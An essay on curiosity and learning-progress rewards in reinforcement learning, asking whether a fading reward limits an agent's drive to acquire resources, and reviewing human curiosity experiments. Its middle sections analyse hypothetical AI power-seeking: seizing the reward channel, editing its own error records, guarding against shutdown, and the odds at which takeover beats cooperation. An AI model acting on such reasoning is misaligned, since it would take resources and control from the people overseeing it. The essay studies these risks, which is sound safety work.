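Gaven and colleagues took an agent that had mastered grasping objects and growing plants, and was making no measurable progress on anything, and gave it a new set of goals. With progress at zero, every way of estimating it was equally uninformative, so the agent had to find its next learnable goal by trying goals at random. Goals involving herbivores made up only 0.7% of the total, but an agent that first picks one of the five expert groups at random finds them 20% of the time. The method with expert groups did discover new areas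 of progress sooner. Global satiation therefore slows exploration even when plenty remains to be learned, because the agent gets no indication of where to look.

Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, examine why this happens. Practising the task with the fastest progress is the best choice if all tasks matter equally, practice on one has no effect on the others, and it does not change how fast the agent can learn later. Otherwise, the value of practising a task has three parts:

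$$\text{value} = \text{progress on this task} + \text{progress on others now} + \text{progress made possible later}$$

Each part should count in proportion to the importance of its tasks. An ordinary progress measure estimates only the first part, and it relies on past improvement, which gives no information about a task at which the agent has never succeeded.

Before training, Pappalardo and colleagues asked a language model which tasks were likely to help with which others, and what the agent should be able to do before attempting each one. They tested the method in Craftax, a survival game with 256 written goals, by making one goal the target and leaving the others available for practice. After about 1.5 billion steps, averaged over five runs, the success rates were:

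| Target | Progress alone | Progress with foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the dungeon | 2% | 44% |
| Have 64 pieces of wood | 0% | 17% |
| Place a furnace | 0% | 79% |

For the wood target, the agent with foresight practised collecting smaller amounts first, then shifted to 64 as it became reliable. Progress on the easier goals could guide training because the method took into account what those goals were useful for.

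The comparison puts progress alone at a disadvantage, though. The baseline gave importance only to the target, so it chose among the other goals at random until it registered progress on the target. When all 256 goals mattered equally, progress alone did better than either an even mix or a preference for intermediate difficulty. In that setting, foresight sped up early learning but made little difference to the final result. It helped more when the agent could use skills it had already learned as subroutines, raising average success from 25.5% to 31.3%.

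It may also be possible to estimate learnability before the main training begins. *Beyond Solvability* (2026) does this for language models by measuring how they respond to each task in a short trial run. Using those estimates to choose mathematics and logic problems made training more data-efficient than training on an even mix. A fixed estimate can't fade as the model masters a task, but it can be combined with a schedule that responds to current performance. *Beyond Solvability* reports further gains from combining them.

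### Why a perfect guarantee requires endless exploration

However well a fading reward performs in experiments, an agent that stops exploring might always be missing something. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study what it would take to rule this out. They consider agents that eventually perform as well as possible in any environment a computer could simulate, including random ones. Formally, a policy $\pi$ is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if in every such environment, with probability 1,

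$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\left[V^*(h_{<t}) - V^\pi(h_{<t})\right] = 0$$

Here $h_{<t}$ is everything that has happened to the agent before step $t$. $V^\pi$ is the discounted reward the agent can expect from then on, and $V^*$ is the expected discounted reward under the best possible policy from the same position. An agent stuck at the bottom of a pit can satisfy the definition if no policy could do better from there.

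Cohen and colleagues prove that such an agent must try everything, over and over again. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action $n$ times and then never again, although the opportunity keeps coming up.
2. There is another possible environment that behaves identically up to this point, but where one more try would bring the maximum reward forever.
3. The agent would never find out which environment it was in, so in the second one it would fall short of the optimum forever.
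4. An agent that is optimal in every environment therefore cannot stop after $n$ tries, whatever $n$ is.

The proof assumes that the agent's real environment doesn't offer near-maximum reward forever. Otherwise the agent could find that reward and reasonably stop exploring.

Trying everything is dangerous if some mistakes are permanent. If a course of action destroys the agent with probability $\varepsilon$ each time, the agent's chance of surviving $n$ tries is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which approaches zero. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it is below 1% after 500 tries. Cohen and colleagues conclude that, with probability 1, the agent will either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation because an advanced agent in the real world would lose much of its ordinary freedom.

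An agent that calculates the value of exploring may stop much earlier. In one of their examples, the safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 at first and may switch to 1 at some unknown step, or never. The agent initially assigns a probability of one half to its never switching, and uses a discount factor of 0.9. Trying the uncertain action once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for the safe action. But if the agent tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action will never switch rises to about 99%. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent sticks with the safe action. That is the right decision given what it knows, even though it will get only half the available reward from step 1,000 onward if the other action switches then.

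A reward that reaches zero and stays there gives no guarantee of this kind, unless something else keeps the agent exploring. But exploration can fade without ever stopping. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes Inq, an agent that is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. Its probability of exploring approaches zero because the information it can gain is finite. Inq still meets the strong definition of optimality, provided it doesn't look too far ahead.

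A simpler schedule shows how exploration can fade without ever stopping. If an agent explores at step $t$ with probability $1/t$, the expected number of explorations is about 14 in the first million steps and grows without limit. With probability $1/t^2$, the expected total never exceeds 1.65. Even $1/t$ can be too little if the agent can learn only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, because the expected number of explorations at those steps adds up to 1. Cohen and colleagues give a similar reason why simple schedules of random exploration fail in general environments, and why Inq bases its exploration on expected information instead.

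How much an agent loses when it stops exploring therefore depends partly on whether it can recover from mistakes. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that an agent can always get back to any state, in which case unnecessary exploration only wastes time. One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He was right never to try it, even though this meant he could never rule out that he was missing a great opportunity.

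However, a fading reward does not protect an agent from an early fatal mistake. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* reports that, in a grid maze where stepping into lava is fatal, agents with LPM succeeded about as often as agents with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human expert. Mentee hands over control more often when it expects to learn more, and the probability that it hands over control approaches zero over time. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor, which is a weaker guarantee than Inq's. It is also only as safe as the mentor's choices.

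## Does a satiable reward limit the pressure to acquire?

An agent that has nothing left to learn seems to have no use for more territory, money or computing power. Suppose that the agent really pursues the reward its designer chose, which trained agents may or may not do. If that reward is learning progress, there is a short argument that its acquisitive pressure must end:

1. Acquiring something pays only if it brings more reward.
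2. The total reward from each skill or prediction has a limit.
3. The agent can reach only finitely many skills and predictions.
4. The available reward therefore runs out, and so does the incentive to acquire.

In symbols, let $e_k$ be the agent's current error on item $k$, and let $K$ be the number of items it could ever reach. If the reward is signed progress and errors never rise, no plan can earn more from now on than

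$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{K} e_k$$

An acquisition that carries a penalty of $c$ is not worth making once $R$ is below $c$. With 100 items and an average remaining error of 0.001, $R$ is 0.1, and the agent would turn down any acquisition with a penalty of 0.2. But if there is no penalty, an agent with $R = 0$ is indifferent to whether it takes the territory.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but "could ever reach" has to be read broadly. $K$ must include everything the agent could reach after any purchase, journey or construction project open to it. An agent that has mastered everything in a building, for example, may still be able to buy a telescope and so have more to learn.

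### Can an agent run out of things to learn?

Schmidhuber once proposed giving a superintelligent AI the single goal of finding simple explanations for everything it had observed. He expected it to value humans because humans produce science and art. *Taking the AI's Perspective*, an essay on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an easier way to reach the goal. The AI could build devices that each turn a short "seed" into complicated data. It could then watch the data and reveal the seed afterward. Yudkowsky raised this objection with Schmidhuber at a conference in 2009.

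Suppose a device turns a 100-bit seed into a million bits that look random. Without the seed, the shortest description the agent can find is about a million bits long. With it, the agent needs only the seed and the generating program, perhaps a few thousand bits. This shortens the description by nearly a million bits, and a second device with a different seed allows a similar reduction. The reward from each device is limited, but the agent can keep building devices for as long as it can get matter and energy.

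The trick would probably fail on the progress rewards that researchers have built. Learning Progress Monitoring and γ-Progress both measure a neural network's error, and an ordinary network would predict the output of a good pseudo-random generator no better than static, even if given the seed. Its error would not fall, so the agent would earn no reward. But the devices could be easier to predict. The task proposer in Absolute Zero can draw on an effectively unlimited supply of programs, many of them learnable, and an agent that could write its own puzzles would mainly need more computing time to work through them.

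Resources also create new things to learn. A robot that acquires a third arm has new movements to practise, and a laboratory lets its owner run experiments that were impossible before. Memory also limits learning, since a network with a billion bits of storage can hold at most a billion bits of knowledge, however rich the world is. Once its storage is full, an agent can learn something new only by forgetting something old, so it has a reason to acquire more memory if it can.

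(Forgetting can reduce the outward pressure, because an agent that can earn its reward by relearning lost skills at home has less reason to go looking for new ones.)

Even a finite supply of learnable things can be too large to be reassuring. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* on Yudkowsky and Soares's site makes this point about satisfiable goals in general. An AI might be fully satisfied, but only after using a whole solar system or galaxy. The reward limits acquisition in practice only if it runs out early, while the agent's acquisitions are still too small to matter to anyone else.

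### Leaving a mastered world

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an agent lives in a closed world of 100 states and has mastered them all. A door leads to unfamiliar territory with enough new material to give a progress reward of 0.1 per step. Each step outside carries a penalty of 0.02, perhaps for energy use.

An agent rewarded for learning progress gets 0 per step inside and 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.08 outside, so it leaves. If it is rewarded for episodic novelty instead, with episodes of 100 steps, every state counts as new again in each episode, so the agent gets 1 per step without leaving. Outside, it would get at most 0.98 after the 0.02 penalty, so it stays.

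With the fading reward, the agent leaves home because everything inside has stopped being rewarding while something outside still is. With the lasting reward, it stays. This is the opposite of what the argument from satiation suggests.

The result for episodic novelty depends on episode length. If each episode lasts 500 steps, the agent runs out of new states inside after 100 steps and averages a reward of only 0.2 per step there, so it leaves as well. A coverage reward gives the agent a lasting reason to expand. An agent rewarded for the entropy of its visits gets $\log 100 \approx 4.61$ per step inside. If the door leads to another 100 states and the agent divides its time evenly among all 200, it gets $\log 200 \approx 5.30$ per step, less an average penalty of 0.01.

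| Reward | Per step, staying inside | Per step, going out | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 0 | 0.08 | leaves |
| Episodic novelty, 100-step episodes | 1 | 0.98 | stays |
| Episodic novelty, 500-step episodes | 0.2 | up to 0.98 | leaves |
| State entropy | 4.61 | 5.29 | expands |

Each further doubling of the territory adds 0.69 per step to the entropy reward, without end. The agent would still stop expanding at some point if every state it held subtracted a fixed penalty $c$ from its reward per step. With $S$ states, it would earn $\log S - cS$ per step, which is highest at $S = 1/c$. With a penalty of 0.001 per state, it would expand to 1,000 states and no further. Diminishing returns combined with a constant penalty per state can therefore limit acquisition even when the reward never fades.

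The progress agent would not settle outside either. If the new territory holds 50 units of progress, the agent uses them up in 500 steps, earning 0.10 per step, and then looks for another door. Suppose the penalty per step is 0.02 in the first region and rises by 0.02 with each new region. In the fifth region the penalty reaches 0.10 and cancels the reward, so the agent stops after exploring four.

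A learning-progress agent gets no reward from a room it has mastered, so it has no reason to hold or defend the room unless it needs it to get somewhere else. The entropy agent must be able to keep visiting all of its states, which gives it a reason to protect its access to them. This difference could matter a good deal to people nearby, although an agent can do plenty of damage in places it doesn't try to keep.

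These comparisons all assume that rewards and penalties stay on a fixed scale. If the training system rescales the progress reward as it fades, a reward of 0.001 may count as much as 0.1 did earlier, and a penalty of 0.02 would then no longer deter the agent.

### Securing a reward that has a ceiling

An agent can have a reason to acquire power even when power cannot raise its maximum reward. Suppose that 100 units of progress are left, and that the agent has a 95% chance of collecting them all before something stops it, and otherwise gets nothing. Backup computers and a guarded building would raise the chance to 99%. The expected gain is 4 units, so they are worth acquiring if the agent gives up less than 4 units to get them. Raising the chance to 99.9% would add another 0.9 units, and raising it to 99.99% another 0.09. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero, so the agent would keep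 taking precautions as long as it could do so without giving anything up.

With learning progress, however, this incentive shrinks as the reward runs out. Raising the chance from 95% to 99% is worth 0.04 when 1 unit is left, and nothing when none is left. An agent that has finished learning also loses no reward if someone switches it off.

A reward that continues for as long as some condition holds is different. At 1 per step with a discount factor of 0.99, future reward is always worth 100, so the move from 95% to 99% is always worth 4. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent could end up pursuing a reward of this kind whatever its designers intended. The designers send a high reward when they are satisfied with the state of the world. The agent may conclude that they were satisfied by sending the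 reward, and no observation can prove it wrong. It then has an incentive to take control of the channel that delivers its reward.

A plainer account on The Decoder describes an agent whose goal is for a camera to see the number 1 forever. However well it protects the camera, it can always use more energy to reduce the remaining risk from asteroids, cosmic rays or interfering humans. The reward never exceeds 1, but that cap doesn't limit how much energy is useful to the agent. The claim that it would defeat humans in the competition for energy depends on further assumptions, including that an agent could gain that much power.

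A progress reward can be relied on to run out only if the agent cannot tamper with the program that measures its progress. If an agent could edit its own error records, it could enter a high error for yesterday and a low one for today, and repeat this every day without learning anything. Its reward would no longer run out, and it would have a permanent reason to guard the records.

Cohen and colleagues discuss several possible remedies, including myopia (caring only about the near future) and risk aversion, and raise concerns about each. One suggestion, from a discussion of risk aversion in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, is that developers should train AIs to have diminishing marginal utility, so that each extra unit of what they want matters less to them. Otherwise an AI might finish its task and then use up the world's resources to make sure it had measured the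 result correctly. Diminishing utility can make that extra certainty worth very little, but the AI still has a reason to pursue it unless doing so carries some drawback or risk. According to the same discussion, risk aversion would not make rebellion a poor bet for AIs powerful enough to be almost certain of succeeding.

An easily satisfied agent may also create something that is harder to satisfy. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, also on Yudkowsky and Soares's site, describes a very lazy person who sees a chance to create a much harder-working servant, since one burst of effort would save a lifetime of it. A progress agent might likewise build machines to gather new material. Once it had learned all it could from that material, it would no longer need the machines, but the progress reward would give it no reason to switch them off.

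### Three ways to restore the limit

A designer can answer many of these objections by restricting what the agent can earn, most simply by computing progress only on a closed list of tasks. Kanitscheider and colleagues measured their Minecraft agent's progress on 107 items. Each success rate can rise from 0 to at most 1, so an agent rewarded for signed progress on such a list could never earn more than 107 in total. In the closed-world example, the unfamiliar territory would give no reward, and each step outside would reduce the agent's total reward by 0.02.

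The agent may still seek resources that help with unfinished tasks on the list, but that incentive ends once it finishes the last task. The drawback is that the agent will not explore anything its designer left out, and a large part of the purpose of curiosity rewards is to make agents explore what their designers did not foresee.

Finite horizons also help limit the pressure to acquire. Suppose that opening the door subtracts 5 from the agent's reward once, after which the agent receives 0.08 per step. It needs 63 steps to come out ahead. With only 50 steps left, it would receive 4 and should stay inside. Discounting has a similar effect. The rewards outside are worth 8 at a discount factor of 0.99, so the agent leaves, but at 0.98 they are worth only 4 and it stays.

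One commenter on the essay *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* makes an extreme version of this argument, that an agent with no long-term rewards within an episode will not care about preserving itself. This defence conflicts with Burda and colleagues' choice to let the intrinsic return continue past "game over", which improved exploration.

The remaining option is to impose a one-time penalty for leaving, which works much better when the reward fades. If the territory outside holds 50 units of progress, a penalty above 50 will keep a progress agent inside, however far ahead it looks. For the episodic-novelty agent with 500-step episodes, leaving is worth up to 0.78 more on every step. The penalty must therefore exceed 78 at a discount factor of 0.99 and 780 at 0.999, and it grows without limit as the factor approaches 1. A fixed penalty can contain an agent with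 a satiable reward, provided that the supply of learnable material outside really is limited and the agent cannot find a way to avoid the penalty.

### A curious AI and its interest in humans

In July 2023, while describing the plans of his new company, xAI, Elon Musk argued publicly that the safest AI would be "maximally curious" and truth-seeking (Shin, 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.*). He said a superintelligence would find humanity much more interesting than its absence, and that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system put together were probably less interesting than humanity.

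Scott Alexander replied within days in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), arguing that an interest in humans does not imply an interest in their welfare. He observed that many scientists are curious about fruit flies and that the flies usually fare badly. The AI might keep half of humanity happy and the other half miserable as a control group, or it might dissect a few thousand people and then study simulations that need few resources.

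Alexander objects that even an AI that found human flourishing interesting would eventually learn a lot about it, become satiated, and want to learn something else. Scientists have sometimes built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, then gone back to less pleasant experiments once they knew. Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would finish studying intelligent life in general and then take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

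This case is like the closed-world example, but with humanity inside the room. The agent loses interest in humans and moves on to the rest of the universe, where it can still find rewards, but the room is made of atoms it could use. Satiation would protect humans only if the agent ran out of everything else worth learning at about the same time as it lost interest in them, or if it left for good without taking anything.

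Alexander also shows how much depends on the definition of curiosity. An agent that valued complexity in the information-theoretic sense might prefer random noise to people, a problem that a learning-progress reward avoids. Another of his examples applies even to an agent whose reward can run out. An AI that wants complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system can get it by emptying the solar system, because removing an object lowers the agent's uncertainty about that place as effectively as studying it would.

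Schmidhuber, who invented the progress reward, makes almost the same prediction as Alexander but is much happier about it. In Scientific American's *Falling Walls* (2017), he wrote that some AIs would remain fascinated with life, at least until they fully understood it, but that most would be more interested in space, which has far more resources than Earth. He predicted that self-replicating robot factories would transform the solar system and, within a few hundred thousand years, the galaxy. Teslarati quotes him as saying he tried to allay Musk's fears by telling him that AIs would at some point lose interest in humans.

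Schmidhuber predicts that curious AIs will lose interest in one planet and expand across the universe, which is hard to reconcile with the hope that fading curiosity limits acquisition. He and Alexander disagree mainly about what happens to the people left behind. On their site, Yudkowsky and Soares give reasons for pessimism that apply even if the AI has no interest in humans. The AI may regard humans as competitors or as people who could build a rival AI, and even if it sees no threat in them, they live where its projects begin.

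Musk defended a more developed version of the idea in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that an AI must exist to understand the universe, and must therefore increase the amount, lifespan and variety of intelligence. That makes growth part of the mission, so this version of curiosity includes pressure to acquire from the start.

When Patel asked why robots would not be more interesting than humans, Musk replied that eliminating humanity would only slightly increase the number of robots, all identical, and would destroy the information humanity holds. He added that these were probabilities, not certainties. His reply relies on a kind of satiation, in which one more copy of the same robot is worth almost nothing to a curious AI, so even a modest interest in humans could outweigh it.

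But Patel pointed out that an AI could have alternatives to humans besides identical robots, since it could turn the same matter into something more interesting. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, another page on Yudkowsky and Soares's site, holds that such uses will inevitably exist. That is a strong claim about the preferences of an unknown mind. Still, Musk's proposal needs humans to be worth keeping compared with the best alternative, which is a much higher standard than beating rocks or duplicate robots.

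A progress reward makes that standard harder to meet, because if the AI finishes studying humans, the value of studying them falls to zero, and any other use of the Earth with a positive value is then worth more. Musk's best answer is probably that humanity keeps changing, so there will always be more to learn. Human safety would then depend on there always being more to learn, in which case the agent's curiosity would never run out.

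### What is left when curiosity runs out

So far, curiosity has been the agent's only source of reward, apart from penalties. If the agent also has a task reward that always increases with its resources, the pressure to acquire more remains after its curiosity ends.

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, again from Yudkowsky and Soares's site, describes an extreme case in which a superintelligence wants to eat tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to use. It cannot work out the best recipe in advance, so it spends its first million years using up one galaxy to try every plausible kind, never the same one twice. Once the expected improvement from another recipe is negligible, it turns all the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it has found and eats that until the end of time.

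A simple model shows how small the exploring phase can be. Suppose the AI can make $N$ cheesecakes, and that after $m$ trials the best recipe has a quality of $1 - 1/m$. If it makes the rest to that recipe, and the trial cakes count for nothing, the total is

$$(N-m)\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)$$

which is highest at $m = \sqrt{N}$. With a billion cheesecakes, the AI should spend about 31,600 on exploration, or 0.003% of the total. Its exploration ends almost at once, and the remaining 99.997% of the resources are as valuable to it as ever.

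An AI whose goal is to make cheesecake needs no curiosity drive. It explores because information helps it make better cheesecake, and it stops when more information is no longer worth the effort. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would most likely explore for this kind of reason, and that one with a built-in curiosity drive might replace it with a calculation of whether information is worth gathering. If so, there may be no separate curiosity reward that could limit acquisition by fading. A commenter on *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* disagrees, at least about how such minds would develop, and expects curiosity drives by default because they are an effective way for an AI to improve its skills during training. In either case, the cheesecake example shows that an AI that stops exploring does not necessarily stop acquiring resources.

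*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a 2026 proposal from Redwood Research, uses satiation deliberately. It starts from the worry that training will give AIs preferences their developers did not intend. Some of these may take almost no resources to satisfy. For example, an AI might want a high score on each task. The paper proposes that developers satisfy such preferences as long as they do not catch the AI undermining their control, and perhaps add a small bonus for good work.

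The reasoning resembles the 95% and 99% example, except that the developers now offer the safe option. Suppose an AI scores 1 if it seizes control and 0 if it tries and fails. If cooperating brings an average score of 0.5, a takeover is attractive whenever its chance of success is above 50%. Now suppose the developers promise a score of 0.99 for cooperating, and the AI is 95% confident that they will keep their word. Cooperating is then worth about 0.94, so a takeover looks better only if its chance of success is above about 94%. Redwood Research accepts that this protection would fail against AIs vastly more powerful than humanity, which could be almost certain of success.

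The proposal's main warning, that satisfying one of an AI's motives leaves the others to determine its behavior, applies to fading curiosity. Suppose an AI is driven 90% by scores and 10% by a desire for long-term power. Once developers satisfy its desire for scores, it might behave almost as though it wanted only power, although the promise of a score would still make it more careful about getting caught. If the other 10% is instead a genuine wish to help, satiation leaves a mostly helpful AI. Redwood Research compares the desire for scores to hunger, which does not make someone a bad person but can drive almost anyone to steal.

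A satiable reward may also reduce effort. An AI with a guaranteed score may stop trying after its tenth failed attempt to write a program. Developers could train it to work harder, but the training might make it harder to satisfy.

Developers can't hand out learning progress as easily as a score, because the agent has to learn something to earn it, but they can supply material to learn from. In the closed-world example, a stream of fresh puzzles worth 0.09 per step would keep the progress agent inside, since leaving is worth only 0.08. Programs could provide such puzzles for a long time with few resources. But the agent would then stay because its curiosity had not run out, and the developers would have to keep supplying puzzles at a level it could still learn from.

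## Does human curiosity fade when there is nothing left to learn?

Experiments have so far given mixed evidence on whether human curiosity follows learning progress or novelty. People looking for a better prize kept returning to a region where they had almost nothing to learn, while people playing freely were somewhat more likely to leave a game when they stopped improving at it.

### Searching for a better prize

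Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, built a maze out of pictures. It had 61 states, each shown as an image on a screen, and three of them were goals worth 2, 3 or 4 Swiss francs. At every other image, the person clicked on one of three disks to bring up the next image. The task was to reach any goal five times, and each search was one episode. The 58 images that were not goals had a hidden layout:

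- Six formed a path to the goals. At each of these, one disk led a step forward and another led to a trap.
- Two were traps, from which one disk led back to the start of the path.
- Fifty formed a random region, which people entered from the fourth image on the path. One disk always led back to the path, and the other two led to random images in the region.

The region is like a noisy TV whose viewer can change the channel. It contains no goal.

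The end of the path almost always led to the same goal. The chance of reaching a different one was around one in 100 million, but the participants did not know this. The researchers assigned the prizes at random, so of the 57 people in the analysis, 21 found 2 francs there, 19 found 3 and 17 found 4. Someone who had found 2 francs could hope to earn up to 8 francs more over the remaining four episodes by finding the best goal, while someone who had found 4 had nothing to gain by looking further.

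The lower the prize, the longer people searched in episodes 2 to 5, and the more of their time they spent in the random region. In the 2-franc group, searches did not get shorter from one episode to the next, although an ideal information-seeking agent's searches would have. The data were 3.7 times as likely if search length had no trend as if it had one (Bayes factor 1/3.7), which is moderate evidence from 21 people. The 95% confidence interval for the average correlation between episode number and search length runs from −0.20 to 0.37, so a slight decline is still possible.

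Modirshanechi and colleagues later asked everyone to draw the connections between a selection of images. Of the 57 people, 30 drew the entire path correctly, and each link was drawn by at least 75% of the 57, so these people had not simply forgotten the way.

The 4-franc group is a cleaner test of curiosity because no better prize existed. Its members searched less than the others, but some still spent a noticeable share of their time in the random region. The analysis may understate this, because Modirshanechi and colleagues excluded four people as inattentive for taking more than three times their group's average number of actions. Three of the four came from the 4-franc group, which originally had 20 members. They may well have been inattentive, but a very curious person would have met the same criterion.

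### Which reward fits the choices

Modirshanechi and colleagues fitted four reinforcement learning models to the choices. All four learned to seek money, and three also had an intrinsic reward:

$$\text{novelty} = -\log p(s'), \qquad \text{surprise} = -\log p(s' \mid s,a), \qquad \text{information gain} = D_{KL}(p_{old}\,\|\,p_{new})$$

Here $p(s')$ is roughly the share of past visits that went to image $s'$, and $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the estimated probability of seeing $s'$ after choosing disk $a$ at image $s$. Information gain measures how much that estimate changes after one more observation.

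These rewards behave differently in the random region. The disk that leads into it brings up any of the 50 images with equal chance. Once a person has learned this, the surprise is $\log 50 \approx 3.9$ every time. If each image accounts for 1% of all visits, its novelty is 4.6 and stays at that level as long as the image's share of visits doesn't change. Information gain, however, fades quickly. For a learner that estimates the probabilities by counting and has seen the images equally often, one more click yields about 0.006 after 50 clicks and 0.0001 after 500.

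The researchers fitted each model to two-thirds of the participants and tested it on the rest. The novelty model best explained most people's choices, followed by information gain, and novelty also fit best within each prize group. The novelty model predicted more than 40% of individual choices in the first episode and more than 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing.

Modirshanechi and colleagues conclude that optimism about finding a better prize determines how much people explore, while novelty determines where they explore. The evidence for the role of optimism comes mainly from differences between the randomly assigned groups. The models don't provide an independent test of it, because they were built to let the balance between money and intrinsic reward change with the prize.

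These results do not establish that human curiosity never runs out. The model's novelty reward depends on each image's share of visits, so like a coverage reward it can last forever. The four candidates did not include a lifetime count bonus, which fades. Modirshanechi and colleagues expect their results to hold for other measures of how rarely a state occurs, but whether the reward fades depends heavily on the measure.

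The region also had more to learn than it seems, because it has 101 random disks, one at the entrance and two at each of the 50 images. A person who had understood the pattern would have had nothing left to learn, but someone who treated each disk separately could still have been learning in the fifth episode.

An earlier experiment had already favoured novelty, in a maze with no random region. Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty is not surprise*, gave 12 people a maze of 10 images and a goal. They took 118 actions on average to find the goal for the first time, whereas random clicking would have taken about 10,000. Xu and colleagues defined the novelty of an image as

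$$N = -\log\frac{C+1}{t+11}$$

where $C$ is the number of visits to it in the first $t$ steps and 11 is the total number of states. An image that someone has visited five times in 50 steps has a novelty of 2.3. If the person then avoids it until step 500, its novelty rises to 4.4, so this reward recovers after disuse.

Surprise instead affected how quickly people learned. After five episodes, the researchers swapped two images without telling participants, who adapted quickly. In the fitted model, people learned more than eight times faster from a highly surprising event than from an expected one. People can therefore learn from surprise without seeking it out. But the "uncertainty-seeking" model that Xu and colleagues tested as an alternative rewarded surprise rather than information gain, so the experiment did not compare novelty with learning progress. The images nearest the goal were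 also the ones people had seen least, so seeking novelty led them in a useful direction. The experiment therefore could not show whether people would still seek novelty when it was useless.

### Free play

In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022) had 55 participants, recruited through a university, play an online game without prizes. The player picked one of three cartoon characters, it hid behind a hedge, and the player guessed where it would reappear. One character reappeared at widely scattered positions around a spot that rarely moved, another reappeared close to a spot that often moved, and the third was in between. Players could switch characters whenever they liked.

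The researchers used a learning model to estimate each player's prediction errors and measured progress as the fall in error from one round to the next. Players were more likely to stay with a character when progress was high. The effect was small. One standard deviation more progress lowered the odds of leaving by 12%, which would reduce a 10% chance of leaving to about 9%. Novelty had no clear effect on when players left.

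When players chose which character to try next, novelty mattered more than expected progress. One standardised unit of extra novelty multiplied the odds of choosing a character by 2.39, compared with 1.27 for expected progress. Novelty's influence weakened as the game went on. A count-based bonus that shrinks with each encounter would behave in much the same way, because it falls more between one encounter and five than between 21 and 25.

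Players may have stayed simply because they liked being right, and left after a miss. This would produce a similar pattern, because a good guess straight after a bad one counts as progress. The analysis of leaving did not include the size of the latest error as a separate factor. The hiding places also kept shifting, and the game ended once any character had hidden 35 times, so it tested how people respond to slower progress but not what they do when they have learned everything.

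(Earlier evidence on whether people follow learning progress was inconsistent. Poli and colleagues describe an experiment by Baranes, Oudeyer and Gottlieb in which adults chose among 64 games. How much progress they reported did not predict what they played next, though self-reports may be a poor measure of progress. A later study by Poli's group, *Exploration in 4-year-old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, used a similar hiding game with 102 children.)

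*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) included games that people could master completely. The 382 participants guessed which of two foods a monster liked. Three families of monsters followed rules of increasing difficulty, and in the fourth the answer was random. After some practice with each family, people made 250 guesses, choosing a family each time. The researchers told about half of them to learn as much as possible for a test, and gave the others no goal.

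| Group | Time on the easiest family | Time on the random family |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting a test | 21% | 37% |
| No goal | 33% | 23% |

People with no goal spent the most time on the family with the least to learn. Curiosity about progress alone does not easily explain this. They may have enjoyed being right, or wanted to finish with little effort, since everyone received $1 regardless of performance. People expecting a test spent the most time on the family that nobody could learn.

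Ten and colleagues then modelled the appeal of each family as a weighted sum:

$$U = w_{PC}\,PC + w_{LP}\,LP$$

$PC$ is the share of correct answers in the last 15 guesses for that family, and $LP$ is the absolute difference between the share in the first 10 of those guesses and the share in the last 9. Using both terms gave the best fit for 71% of the people expecting a test and 74% of those with no goal. People whose choices mainly followed progress spent less time on the random family than those who mainly sought low scores. They were also more likely to master all three learnable families (64% compared with 35%).

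However, people can be sensitive to progress without being attracted to it. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average weight on progress was only 0.08 for people with no goal and 0.06 for those expecting a test, with standard deviations above 0.6. With averages this close to zero and so much variation, at least a sixth of the people in each group must have had a negative weight, meaning they tended to avoid families where their scores were changing.

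Absolute progress counts luck as progress, as it does for the robotic-arm agent CURIOUS. When someone guesses at random, the two shares differ by about 0.14 on average, so an unlearnable game shows more absolute progress than a mastered one.

Ten, Gottlieb and Oudeyer (2021), in *Intrinsic Rewards in Human Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, reanalysed 159 people from the group with no goal, using 16 models with different combinations of success rate, uncertainty about the outcome, and recent changes in each. The model that was best for the most people used success rate and both kinds of change, but other combinations fitted many people better. A single reward that either fades or lasts is probably too simple a description of human curiosity.

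### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What people did | Explanations compared | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | looked for a goal in a predictable maze | novelty, surprise, exploration without an intrinsic reward | novelty |
| Modirshanechi and colleagues | looked for prizes in a partly random maze | novelty, surprise, information gain, no intrinsic reward | novelty |
| Poli and colleagues | played freely with three characters | progress, novelty, random switching | progress for leaving, novelty and progress for choosing |
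| Ten and colleagues | chose among four guessing games | success rate, progress | both together |

Money probably explains much of the difference. The people who had found 2 francs knew that better goals existed. Once they had explored the path and the traps, the random region was the obvious place left to look, so a sensible person seeking money and a person seeking novelty would both have gone there. Modirshanechi and colleagues agree that continuing to search was economically rational for this group, but argue that they explored the random region too much.

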